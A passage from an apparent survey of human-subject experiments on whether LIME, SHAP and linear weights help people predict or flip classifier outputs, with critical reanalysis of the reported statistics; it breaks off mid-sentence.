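Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it revealed the reasons behind the classifier's output. LIME got the highest average rating on both kinds of data, 5.36 on income records and 4.78 on reviews, even though it had barely improved participants' predictions on reviews.

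Hase and Bansal also checked whether people predicted more accurately on items whose explanations they rated highly. They used the second round of the counterfactual test, in which participants rated each explanation and made a prediction about the same input. On reviews, with 640 responses, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On income records, with 515 responses, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so the test found no clear relationship between ratings and accuracy. It also did not rule out a strong one, since a gain of five points for each step on a seven-point scale would be large. Hase and Bansal accept that they have not shown ratings and success to be unrelated.

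*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) adapted the forward test to programs that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The 36 participants rated LIME above SHAP and Anchors on all three questions about usefulness. Yet after they saw LIME's explanations, their accuracy in predicting the detectors' verdicts fell from 74.1% to 64.4% (p = .006). With SHAP, accuracy rose slightly, from 75.5% to 77.8%, which could easily be chance.

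The LIME explanations may have been misleading in that case. As an automatic check of faithfulness, Schoenegger and colleagues spliced together sentences by people and by a language model, then tested whether the highest-scoring word came from the kind of text the detector had reported. LIME passed this check no more often than random scores did. LIME also displayed only ten words, whereas SHAP scored every word, and people may simply have found the shorter display easier to read.

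### A funny moment and a bittersweet film

Hase and Bansal describe two items from the counterfactual test that show when word weights help. In one, the review classifier labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to say whether the output would change when the sentence was edited to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The classifier still labelled it positive.

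LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which added up to 1.04 with the baseline. The main negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with another unfavourable word, so the display suggested that the sentence would stay positive.

This conclusion holds even if the reader is wrong about the new word. In another review, which praises a film-maker because "he has actually bothered to construct a real story", LIME gave "bothered" a weight of −0.44. If "bothers" counted just as heavily here, the total would still be about 0.60. Before the explanations, 3 of 6 responses to this item were correct, compared with 5 of 6 afterwards. These figures combine LIME with Prototype, and the gain is two correct answers, so the item illustrates how weights can help but is no evidence that they usually do.

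The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the classifier also labelled positive. The edit changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which the classifier labelled negative. After seeing the explanations, participants got 7 of 13 responses right, and no method had improved on its earlier result.

LIME's display for the original sentence had a baseline of 0.91 and five words with weights smaller than 0.04. The edit replaced three of those words. A participant who crossed out all five would still be left with the baseline, which is firmly positive, so correct arithmetic would have led to the wrong answer.

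Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to find the words that the output depended on. But LIME's weights for the original words may have been right, and the new words may have changed the output. "Devoid", for example, is probably rare in favourable reviews. Either way, the weights did not help with this edit. They helped with the other sentence because two words accounted for most of the score and the edit did not change them.

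### How firm is the income result?

A p-value of .014 means that if LIME had no effect, a change at least this large would turn up by chance 1.4% of the time. But Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons of this kind, five methods on two kinds of data. If the ten were independent and none of the methods had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be

$$1-(1-0.014)^{10} \approx 0.13$$

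or about 13%. The comparisons were not fully independent, since everyone with the same kind of data answered the same items, so this is a rough figure. A common strict correction for ten comparisons requires a p-value below .005, which LIME's result does not meet.

The result also comes from very few people. LIME's figure for income records is based on 179 responses, probably from three or four students, since the average test produced about 56. Hase and Bansal collected at least three full tests for each combination and then assigned the remaining participants to Composite. They calculated the margins by repeatedly resampling their participants and items. With only a few participants, this method tends to give margins that are too narrow, because it cannot represent the kinds of people who did not take part.

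Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With a margin of 8.83 points, only a gain of roughly nine points or more could be significant here. If LIME's true effect on income records is five points, it could have reached significance only if this experiment overestimated it. *MaNtLE*, which followed the same procedure on income records, found little advantage for LIME.

The contrast between the two kinds of data is weaker still. LIME's gain was 10.3 points larger on income records than on film reviews. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is

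$$\sqrt{8.83^2+9.58^2} \approx 13.0$$

The true difference between tables and text could therefore be anywhere from about −3 to +23 points. The experiment does not establish that LIME works better on tables, even though LIME's effect was statistically significant for only one of the two.

The result for reviews is also inconclusive on its own. Its margin of error is almost ten points, so the experiment would have detected a true gain of five points less than one time in five. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide margins, and say that other methods may help to a degree they could not measure.

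It is also unclear which test produced the gain on income records. Chen and colleagues present the rise from 70.7% to 81.9% as a result for forward simulation, but it combines forward and counterfactual responses, and Hase and Bansal did not publish separate figures for income records. Chen and colleagues trained software to do the forward task and got the same ranking. After 16 training examples, the software was right 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% without explanations. However, it received an explanation of each record it had to predict, so its success shows that LIME's weights carry information about the output they explain. The students in the forward test saw 16 explained records and then had to predict the classifier's output for others without explanations.

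### Seeing the same items twice

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise the experiment because participants saw the same items first without explanations and then with them. People may do better the second time even if the explanations don't help. Colin and colleagues used separate groups in their own experiment on saliency maps.

Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement can be due only to the explanations is too strong, because participants in the forward test also studied the 16 examples a second time and had a second chance to think about each question. Someone who noticed on the second reading that the classifier favoured married people would improve without any help from LIME.

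The results for the other methods are partial evidence that practice alone does not explain LIME's 11-point gain on income records. The people who used those methods had the same practice, so if practice alone could raise accuracy by 11 points, it should have done so in their groups too. Their gains on income records ranged from 0.33 to 5.27 points, with an average of about 3, and their changes on reviews ranged from −1.93 to +3.80. Subtracting the average of 3 from LIME's gain leaves about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 10 if the groups are independent.

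This reply holds only if the other explanations did no harm. If Composite, with its four explanations at once, confused people as much as practice helped them, practice would seem to have no effect. A group that went through both rounds without seeing explanations would have shown the effect of practice alone, but the experiment did not include one.

Another experiment suggests that practice does little to improve accuracy, at least with text. Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, ran the same four phases with 241 people from their university. The classifier picked out Amazon reviews that were unrelated to the product, chocolate bars. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted the classifier's output for 10 reviews, saw the examples again with explanations and predicted the same 10 reviews again. Accuracy fell by 0.5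 points for people who saw the five most influential words according to SHAP, rose by 0.4 for people who read explanations by the language model GPT-3, and fell by 3.4 for people who saw explanations based on frequent words.

This experiment also gives a much more precise estimate for word scores than Hase and Bansal's. The SHAP group had 89 people, and the spread of their results implies a margin of about three points, so a large benefit is unlikely for this classifier and these ten reviews. The main weakness is that Novoa-Paradela and colleagues balanced the reviews by class but not by whether the classifier was right. Anyone can tell whether a review is about chocolate, and the researchers suspect that some participants relied on their own judgement instead of trying to predict the classifier's answer.

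Schoenegger and colleagues used the same before-and-after order and concede that it makes the effect of explanations hard to separate from growing familiarity with the texts. They argue that methods can still be compared fairly because everyone gets equal practice. The same argument supports comparing LIME with the other methods on income records, but that comparison has a margin of about 10 points.

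Colin and colleagues also object that participants saw the true labels, which they consider unnecessary and a possible source of bias. But participants saw the labels in both rounds, so the labels alone could hardly produce a gain between rounds. A gain could also occur because a group that scored low by chance in the first round would tend to improve anyway. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the groups with the largest gains had started above the average or within 1.15 points of it.

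### Why tables might be easier than sentences

If the contrast is real, there are several plausible explanations for it. The experiment could not distinguish between them because the income and review conditions used different data, classifiers and edits. It tested only the explanation based on memory, and only indirectly.

The simplest explanation is that a table has a few fixed columns, while a text can contain any word. In the forward test, participants saw 16 explanations with up to five weights each, or about 80 weights in total. An income record has about a dozen columns, so participants would see each one six or seven times, often enough to notice that marriage usually raises the score. Most words in film reviews would appear only once, and knowing the weight of "cynical" helps only if another review uses the word. Hase and Bansal said in their talk that individual words are "probably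 a suboptimal feature space", and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the very large number of possible clues helps to explain their poor results.

However, LIME's weights can change from one record to the next even when the columns are fixed. *Incremental XAI* (2024) gives the example of a 66-year-old house for which LIME lowers the predicted price by $7,100 for every extra point of quality grade. That weight applies to this house and similar ones, and a reader who uses it for a very different house may be badly wrong. On the paper's house sales, LIME's estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $32,000, compared with $68,000 for a single set of weights applied to every house. LIME was more accurate for the house it explained, but *Incremental XAI* hypothesizes that its changing weights make it very hard for people to predict the model's output for new cases. If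 so, people using LIME should have trouble with the forward test even on tabular data.

The edits may also have suited tables better than text. When LIME explains a table, it usually switches a column off by giving it another value from the data, and the edits to income records did much the same. The weight for "married" is then a reasonable guide to the effect of changing it to "divorced". When LIME explains a text, it removes words, but Hase and Bansal's edits replaced them, and the display has no weight for the replacement, as with "crass" and "devoid". This could explain a difference between tables and text in the counterfactual test, where having few columns to learn matters less.

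A further possibility is that LIME's weights for text are often small and scattered, as in the "bittersweet" sentence, where five weights below 0.04 were of little use to a reader. One could test this by sorting the items by the size of their largest weights and comparing participants' accuracy across them. Hase and Bansal instead discuss the two sentences as examples, chosen to show a success and a failure.

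They conclude from the same examples that explanations need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) defines both terms. In the simplest case, a feature is necessary if changing it alone changes the output, and sufficient if the output stays the same whatever happens to the other features. Suppose a model adds 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for three features and outputs "yes" when the sum reaches 0.5. With all three present, the sum is 0.6. The first feature is necessary, because the sum without it is only 0.2, but it is not sufficient, because it gives only 0.4 by itself. Neither of the others is necessary, because the sum without one of them is still 0.5. A participant facing a counterfactual question needs to know which features are necessary, and can't tell this from a weight without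 also working out how far the total is from the threshold.

This is a real limitation of feature scores, but it can hardly explain why LIME did better on income records, because it affects them too. In the Adult income data, Mothilal and colleagues found that the features with the highest LIME and SHAP scores were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's output. They could change the output more often by altering features outside the top three than by altering any one of the top three.

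The remaining explanation is memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples while making predictions. Sixteen explanations are a lot to remember, and they are probably easier to summarise when they cover the same dozen columns than when they cover scattered words. If memory is the main obstacle, explanations should help more in the counterfactual test, where they stay in view, than in the forward test.

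For four of the five methods, the change in accuracy was better in the counterfactual test, where explanations appear next to the inputs. The difference was 12 points for Prototype and 9 for Composite, and Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype may help only when people can see its explanations alongside the inputs. LIME's gain was almost the same in both tests. This counts somewhat against memory as the main obstacle for LIME, but the margins of error are wide, and accuracy before the explanations was about seven points lower in the counterfactual test, which left more room for improvement. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) reduced the memory load by giving people a test item after every two training items, and explanations still did not clearly help them predict a text classifier's outputs.

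## SHAP values and linear weights on tabular data

LIME's weights for income records were approximate and changed from one record to the next. If this made them less helpful to people, exact weights that stay the same for every record should help more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested such weights in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. The weights were the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts apartment prices. These coefficients describe the whole model rather than one output, so they are not strictly feature attributions, but multiplying a coefficient by an apartment's value for that feature gives the feature's exact contribution to the predicted price.

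### Two coefficients or eight

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They saw eight features of each apartment, including the number of bathrooms, floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. One version of the model used only bathrooms and floor area, and the other used all eight features. Both had the same constant and the same coefficients for those two features, and the researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. Four groups each saw one version, either with its coefficients or with only an indication of which features it used, and a fifth group had no model.

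After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The coefficients stayed on the screen during the test, so memory mattered much less than in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

The table shows the average error in guessing the model's prediction for the ten ordinary apartments, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported it in the final 2021 version of the paper. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten. The last column, from the first experiment, shows people's own price estimates for an unusual apartment that the model valued at $1.5 million.

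| Model | Coefficients | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment | Own estimate, unusual apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | Visible | $132,000 | $12,000 | $1.48 million |
| Two features | Hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features | Visible | $261,000 | $26,000 | $1.38 million |
| Eight features | Hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 | $1.25 million |

With two features, showing the coefficients reduced the error by 36% in the first experiment and 40% in the second. These large gains come from much bigger samples than any result for LIME.

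With eight features, people who saw the coefficients did worse than people who did not. The paper's significance test compares the visible eight-feature group with the other three groups combined, so the good results for two features make the contrast look stronger. The two eight-feature groups differ by $22,000, which is about two standard errors, based on a rough estimate of $10,500 for the standard error from the published statistics. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, so showing eight coefficients probably hurt performance slightly overall.

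Even the best group did poorly, given the information it had. A calculator was enough to work out each prediction to within $50,000, the largest error that rounding can add. For an apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot come to $1,776,000, and a negative constant brings this down to about $1.5 million. The average error was $132,000, so many people must have been estimating rather than calculating. The eight-feature version adds six more multiplications and has a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think may have confused people.

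The test therefore measured whether people could read a formula and do the sum more than whether they had learned how the model behaves. A pilot for the third experiment gave weak evidence of learning. People estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model and its prediction for that apartment. Those who had seen the two coefficients with earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than other people did.

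In the first experiment, among people who could not see the coefficients, those who knew that the model used only two features had an average error $33,000 lower than those who knew that it used eight, although the predictions were the same. Knowing which columns to ignore seems to help. In the second experiment the difference was only $2,000, or about 9% of the error, so this benefit is less certain than the effect of the coefficients.

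### The overpriced bathrooms

The unusual apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom in 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit the high price the model put on bathrooms. Nobody would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in such a small apartment, so a sensible person should estimate a price well below the model's $1.5 million.

People who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than people who did not (p = .003). The group that best predicted the model's output, with an average estimate of $1.48 million, barely corrected it. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

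People who couldn't see the coefficients apparently assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they expected a lower prediction than it gave. Their low guess may have helped them estimate the price, because it was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's high prediction more accurately and may have stuck to it in their own estimates.

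The third experiment measured how far people move their own estimates towards the model's prediction. People estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those shown its coefficients then corrected it about as much as the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that people's earlier guesses and an overload of information might together explain why this result differed from the first two, and designed the fourth experiment to test this. It had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model and left out the step of guessing its prediction. Visible coefficients again led to smaller corrections, so people's earlier guesses cannot be the whole explanation. The difference was no longer significant when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

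The researchers conclude that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. That is plausible for eight coefficients, but less so for the two in the fourth experiment. Alternatively, the coefficients may have made the price look justified, because people could see how the model calculated the $1.5 million. The red message would have helped in either case.

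On ordinary apartments, people did not follow the model more closely when they were able to predict its output. Their estimates differed from its predictions by $155,000 on average when the model had two visible coefficients and by $151,000 when it had eight hidden ones. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted its predictions.

### Few people have predicted a model from SHAP values

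Each SHAP value is already a feature's contribution to the output, so readers don't have to multiply a weight by the feature's value. Almost no studies have tested whether this helps people predict a model's outputs on tabular data. Researchers have shown SHAP values to many people, but mostly to measure something else.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 159 people to judge whether a classifier's positive outputs were correct, as a bank employee does when checking fraud alerts. All participants saw the classifier's confidence score, with or without SHAP values, so they already knew its output and had to predict the true outcome.

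In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten people from the Adult income data, first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them, and a further test showed that the true difference was probably smaller than five points. The second experiment, with 57 people and data on school grades, also found no significant benefit, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

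The SHAP values changed what people thought about. For one pupil, 8 of 27 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the pupil's plans for higher education, compared with 1 of 17 who did not see them. In the income experiment, one group of students used SHAP to question the classifier's output instead of predicting it. They noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's score, which seemed backwards, and suspected that the true probability was higher.

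Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, had 796 crowd workers choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices. The task did not require workers to predict either model's output. They saw bar charts of SHAP values, of coefficients from two kinds of linear regression, or of random numbers as a placebo. They chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random numbers. Most of SHAP's advantage came from a version of the data with extra, mostly empty columns, where the rates were 69.5% and 60.2%. Workers shown random numbers should have been right 50% of the time, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that some people chose the model with the lower displayed error, despite instructions not to.

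The charts showed between 1 and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on people's choices. People can compare two bar charts by looking at the longest bars. The number of features did matter in the apartment experiments, where people had to combine all the contributions to predict a price, so each extra feature added work.

Other experiments also provide no clear evidence about whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four common types of explanation and included understanding of the model among their criteria, but participants judged the true outcome, either whether a defendant would reoffend or what kind of tree covered an area of forest. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave a spreadsheet of SHAP values to 40 people in supervised sessions and to 107 crowd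 workers. Their main result was that people thought they understood the model, but became less sure when the researchers examined them on it. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) measured usability and satisfaction among ten novices and ten experts who used SHAP alongside two global methods.

The one favourable simulation result comes from Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), who used Shapley values to divide a model's output among its features before SHAP was named. Weerts and colleagues report that this study found a significant improvement in forward simulation, but do not give the size of the improvement, the number of participants or the kind of data, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

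With text, neither Novoa-Paradela and colleagues nor Schoenegger and colleagues found a clear change after people saw SHAP values. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the most recent forward-simulation study with feature scores, had people predict a simulated classifier's outputs from coloured stretches of time-series plots rather than from SHAP values in a table. The evidence is therefore too limited to say that SHAP fails on tables, and it gives no good reason to expect the LIME result to carry over.

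### How people use weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested linear weights more recently in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features for each. They then imitated each network with two simpler models, a set of linear weights and a decision tree, and showed participants one or both. In the main experiment, 340 people predicted the networks' outputs (forward simulation) and tried to reverse them by changing one feature at a time (counterfactual simulation). Participants made these changes themselves, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed.

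Weights helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People found the tree harder to use from memory than when they could see it. They did worse on the counterfactual task than on the forward one. The explanations were again global, but the results suggest that the usefulness of weights depends partly on the model and not just on the reader.

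In an earlier round, 24 students thought aloud while they worked. The researchers had replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2", which made it harder to rely on outside knowledge. Some students multiplied weights by values and added the results, but only roughly and only for the features that seemed important. One looked mainly at a mushroom's height and width and the constant. Others skipped the multiplication, remembered only which type each feature pushed towards, and judged by eye whether its value was high or low. When the numbers were larger, calculating seems to have worked less well than judging by eye.

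One student said that the sum was hard to judge when it was close to zero, the point at which the output changes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built this difficulty into a computer model of their participants. It measures how clearly the weights favour one answer by

$$e = \frac{\left|\sum_r w_r x_r\right|}{\sum_r \left|w_r x_r\right|}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of feature $r$ and $x_r$ is its value. If every contribution points the same way, $e$ is 1. Contributions of +6 and −5 give 1/11, or about 0.09, because they nearly cancel out, and the simulated person takes longer and makes more mistakes. SHAP values cancel out in the same way. A display that includes their total removes the problem, but it also gives away the output, which is why Chen and colleagues' software could predict outputs almost perfectly from SHAP values.

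Counterfactual questions also require working out how far to change a feature. To change the predicted type of one mushroom, a student calculated that the sum had to fall by 290 and that each unit of height counted for 90. The student divided 290 by 90, got a little over three, and lowered the height by four. Another student lowered a wine's alcohol to its minimum and found that the weight was too small to change the output. Some people avoided the calculation by repeating an edit from an earlier item, which was the least effective strategy.

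SHAP values make this calculation harder in one respect, because they do not show how much the output changes per unit. In the two-feature apartment model, the SHAP value for bathrooms is $350,000 times the difference between this apartment's number of bathrooms and the average. If the average were 1.5, a three-bathroom apartment would get a score of $525,000 for bathrooms. A reader who wants to know the price with two bathrooms might subtract the whole score, or a third of it ($175,000), but the price would fall by $350,000. To work that out, the reader would need to know the average and that the model is linear.

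### The same scores from two different models

Shapley values can hide interactions between features, and better arithmetic would not fix this. In the income example at the beginning, the person with a degree and long hours got Shapley values of 0.25 for the degree and 0.35 for the hours, with a baseline of 0.3. A different model without interactions, in which a degree always adds 0.25 and long hours always add 0.35, would give the same three numbers for this person.

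| Case | Output with interaction | Output without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Degree removed | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Long hours removed | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Both removed | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, removing either fact changes the first model's prediction but not the second's. Someone who sees only the SHAP values for the original person cannot tell which model produced them. They would need explanations for several people, including some with only one of the two facts, and would have to notice that the SHAP value for a degree changes with working hours.

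The apartment model had no interactions, so its coefficients were the same for every apartment. This makes the result for eight features more discouraging for SHAP, because people struggled even when the weights were exact and visible. With a more complex model, they would have to do the same arithmetic with scores that change from case to case.

### Sentences in place of scores

One response is to give people explanations that are easier to apply. In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava trained a language model of the same name on about 200,000 artificial classification tasks. It takes about ten records with a classifier's outputs and writes an if-then sentence describing the pattern it finds. They compared these sentences with LIME and Anchors on the Adult income data, using only the five most informative columns.

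Twenty-three crowd workers predicted a model's outputs for new and edited records before and after they saw explanations. With explanations written as sentences, predictions improved in 46% of cases and got worse in 19%. With LIME and Anchors, more predictions got worse than improved. In a pilot, workers had trouble with words such as "seldom", so the researchers replaced such words with levels of confidence.

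This conflicts with the gain for LIME that Hase and Bansal found on the same dataset. The difference may be partly due to the participants, since Hase and Bansal's students had relevant training and the crowd workers were not required to have any. Both groups were also small enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

A separate group of 25 people, all with at least some university education, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. They gave the sentences 3.44 overall and LIME 2.16, and struggled to understand LIME's scores. Some thought the sentences lacked detail. Hase and Bansal's students, by contrast, had rated LIME above every other method.

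LIME explains one record, while a MaNtLE sentence describes a group of records, so it is closer to what someone needs to predict a new case. The comparison therefore does not show that words are better than numbers. A fairer test would put LIME's weights into words or show the group pattern as numbers.

However, MaNtLE's sentences did not seem to contain more information than LIME's explanations. When software applied the explanations to new records, LIME did about as well on two of the classifiers as a version of MaNtLE that had seen up to 80 examples, several times more than the version in the human test. If people still predicted better with the sentences, it was probably because the sentences were simpler.

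## Highlighted words in genuine and fake hotel reviews

Hase and Bansal found almost no gain from LIME on film reviews, but their participants had to rely on memory and could judge for themselves whether a critic liked the film. Arora and colleagues tried to reduce both problems in an experiment with 173 crowd workers. The workers guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident. Highlighted words did not make their guesses more accurate, but a list of words that counted towards each answer improved their editing, even after the list had disappeared from the screen.

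### Why fake reviews

People classify only about 60% of these hotel reviews correctly, and guessing would give 50%. In the experiment, a logistic regression classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, was right 87.8% of the time. A second classifier was right 89.8% of the time. It used BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

Ignoring the classifier and simply judging the text therefore hardly works with hotel reviews. If people's mistakes are unrelated to BERT's, someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with BERT on

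$$0.6 \times 0.898 + 0.4 \times 0.102 \approx 0.58$$

or about 58% of reviews. The first term covers reviews that both get right, and the second covers reviews that both get wrong. People's own opinions therefore interfere less, and it also matters less whether the test items are balanced by correctness.

Arora and colleagues also wanted a task in which classifiers rely on clues that people would not expect. In their example, "My" and "family" are highlighted as evidence for "fake", perhaps because fake reviews tend to mention outside matters instead of details about the hotel. Nguyen's workers had made mistakes on words like these, whose effect on the classifier does not match their ordinary meaning. But participants know little that would help them with this task, so highlights could fail here and still be useful for an easier one.

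### Guessing and editing

Each worker spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, so workers never had to remember a lesson for long before using it.

For each training review, the worker first guessed the classifier's output. The worker then saw the real output, the classifier's confidence and, in most groups, highlights on the words with the highest scores. The worker had three minutes to try to reverse the output by editing the review. The output, confidence and highlights updated a few seconds after each change.

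The edits had to preserve the experience the guest described. Workers could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but they could not make up a complaint about unfriendly staff. They followed the same procedure for the test reviews without highlights, although they still saw how each edit changed the classifier's confidence.

The workers made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's response to some 225 different texts, far more than the 16 examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test. The control groups could experiment in the same way, so any difference between groups should come from the explanations.

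The study had seven groups of about 25 people each. Two groups worked with the logistic regression, one with its word weights and one without. The other five worked with BERT. One of these saw no explanation, and the other four each saw a different one: LIME scores, integrated gradients, or one of two explanations taken from a linear model that imitates BERT. The table gives the results for each group, counting a review as flipped if the worker's edits reversed the classifier's output.

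| Classifier | Explanation on training reviews | Correct guesses (%) | Training reviews flipped (%) | Test reviews flipped (%) | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| | Its own word weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| | LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| | Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
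| | Imitation's word weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| | Imitation's word weights and word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

### Guesses that did not improve

No explanation clearly improved the guesses. Workers in the BERT control group were right 57.1% of the time, almost exactly what they could have achieved by judging the reviews themselves. After adjusting for differences between sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated LIME's effect at zero, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to +5.4 points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

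These figures combine the training and test reviews, because workers always guessed before they saw an explanation. This triples the number of guesses but includes early ones, made when workers had seen few explanations or none. A late improvement could therefore have gone unnoticed. If highlights began to help only halfway through and then added eight points, the combined figure would show a gain of about four.

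The result for the logistic regression is more discouraging than the results for BERT, because the workers saw the model's true weights. The model calculates the probability that a review is fake as

$$P(\text{fake}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of word $j$, $b$ is a constant, and $x_j$ measures how often the word occurs in the review, with less credit for words that are common in all reviews. The weights are the same for every review. If "family" counts towards "fake" in one review, it does so in all of them.

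LIME may fail to help people because its scores are inaccurate, or because they are accurate only for the review they explain. The logistic regression's weights are exact and apply to every review, but seeing them raised people's accuracy by only 1.4 points. The adjusted estimate was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 6.7, so a modest benefit is possible. But more faithful scores alone would probably not help much, since people gained so little from exact ones.

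The difficulty of using so many weights remains. For each new review, workers would have had to remember the weights they had seen, guess the others and add them all up. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people struggled to combine just eight coefficients, even though these stayed on the screen.

### Editing after the highlights had gone

Workers who could see the logistic regression's weights flipped the model's prediction on 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. On the test reviews, without the weights, they flipped 16.0%, compared with 15.0% in the control group. The workers had evidently used the highlights to choose their edits, but they applied little of what they learned to new reviews.

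Participants who saw the weights lowered the model's confidence on test reviews by about three points more than the control group did. Arora and colleagues present this as a benefit of the weights and report a p-value below .05. However, their table of estimated effects lists it only as p < .1, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 points. Because the interval includes zero, the gain is better treated as uncertain.

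Integrated gradients helped workers flip BERT's predictions while the highlights were visible. During training, workers who saw the highlights flipped the prediction for 23.6% of reviews, compared with 15.0% in the control group. In the test, when the highlights were hidden, they flipped 13.6%, compared with 12.4% in the control group.

LIME did not help even when its highlights were on the screen and changed with every edit, so forgetting cannot explain its failure. The workers also used the highlights. With LIME, 57% of first deletions and 67% of first substitutions were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of words, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Both shares were higher than with any other explanation. But editing these words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted most strongly by integrated gradients or the linear imitation. The LIME group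 flipped 7.7% of the test reviews, against 12.4% for the control group, though this difference could easily be chance.

### A linear imitation of BERT

The best explanation for the BERT editing task came from a separate linear model. Arora and colleagues collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, recorded BERT's output for each one, and trained the linear model to reproduce these outputs without using labels for which reviews were fake. The linear model matched BERT on 88.2% of the reviews.

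One group of workers saw the imitation model's weights as highlights. Another group saw the highlights and, during training, a list of the 20 words with the highest weights for each class. The group with the list flipped the classification of 31.6% of the test reviews, or about 79 out of 250, compared with about 31 out of 250 in the control group. The estimated effect was 18.7 percentage points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. This was by far the clearest benefit on test reviews.

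The evidence for the highlights without the list is weaker. Workers who saw only the highlights flipped 21.3% of the test reviews. The estimated effect was 7.3 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 15.4, so it may have been chance, although Arora and colleagues count the result as a success.

A global list has practical advantages for someone editing a new review. The imitation gives each word one weight for every review, and its list includes words that a worker can add, whereas local highlights only mark words already there. In the group with the list, about 18% of insertions on test reviews contained a listed word, and about 17% of deletions removed one.

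This does not prove that global explanations are better than local ones in general. The list summarised BERT's behaviour on thousands of reviews, whereas the LIME group saw scores for only 20 training reviews and their edited versions. A fairer comparison would use a list of the words with the highest average LIME scores across the same 13,700 reviews. If that list worked equally well, the benefit would come from summarising many reviews rather than from the linear imitation. The workers took part online and could have copied down the 40 words, so the experiment is better evidence that they could use the list than that they had learned it.

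### Whether editing measures the same understanding

Workers who had seen the word list were the best at editing, but they predicted BERT's output correctly 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than the control group. The imitation model behind the list matched BERT's output on 88.2% of the TripAdvisor reviews. That figure may overstate how well the model imitated BERT, because most TripAdvisor reviews are presumably genuine and a model could match many of BERT's outputs by always answering "genuine". Even so, the model's weights probably contained far more information about BERT than the workers used in their guesses.

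The formula for the logistic regression shows how someone could edit well and predict badly. To predict the output, a person needs to know whether the whole sum $s$ is above or below zero. An edit changes the sum by roughly

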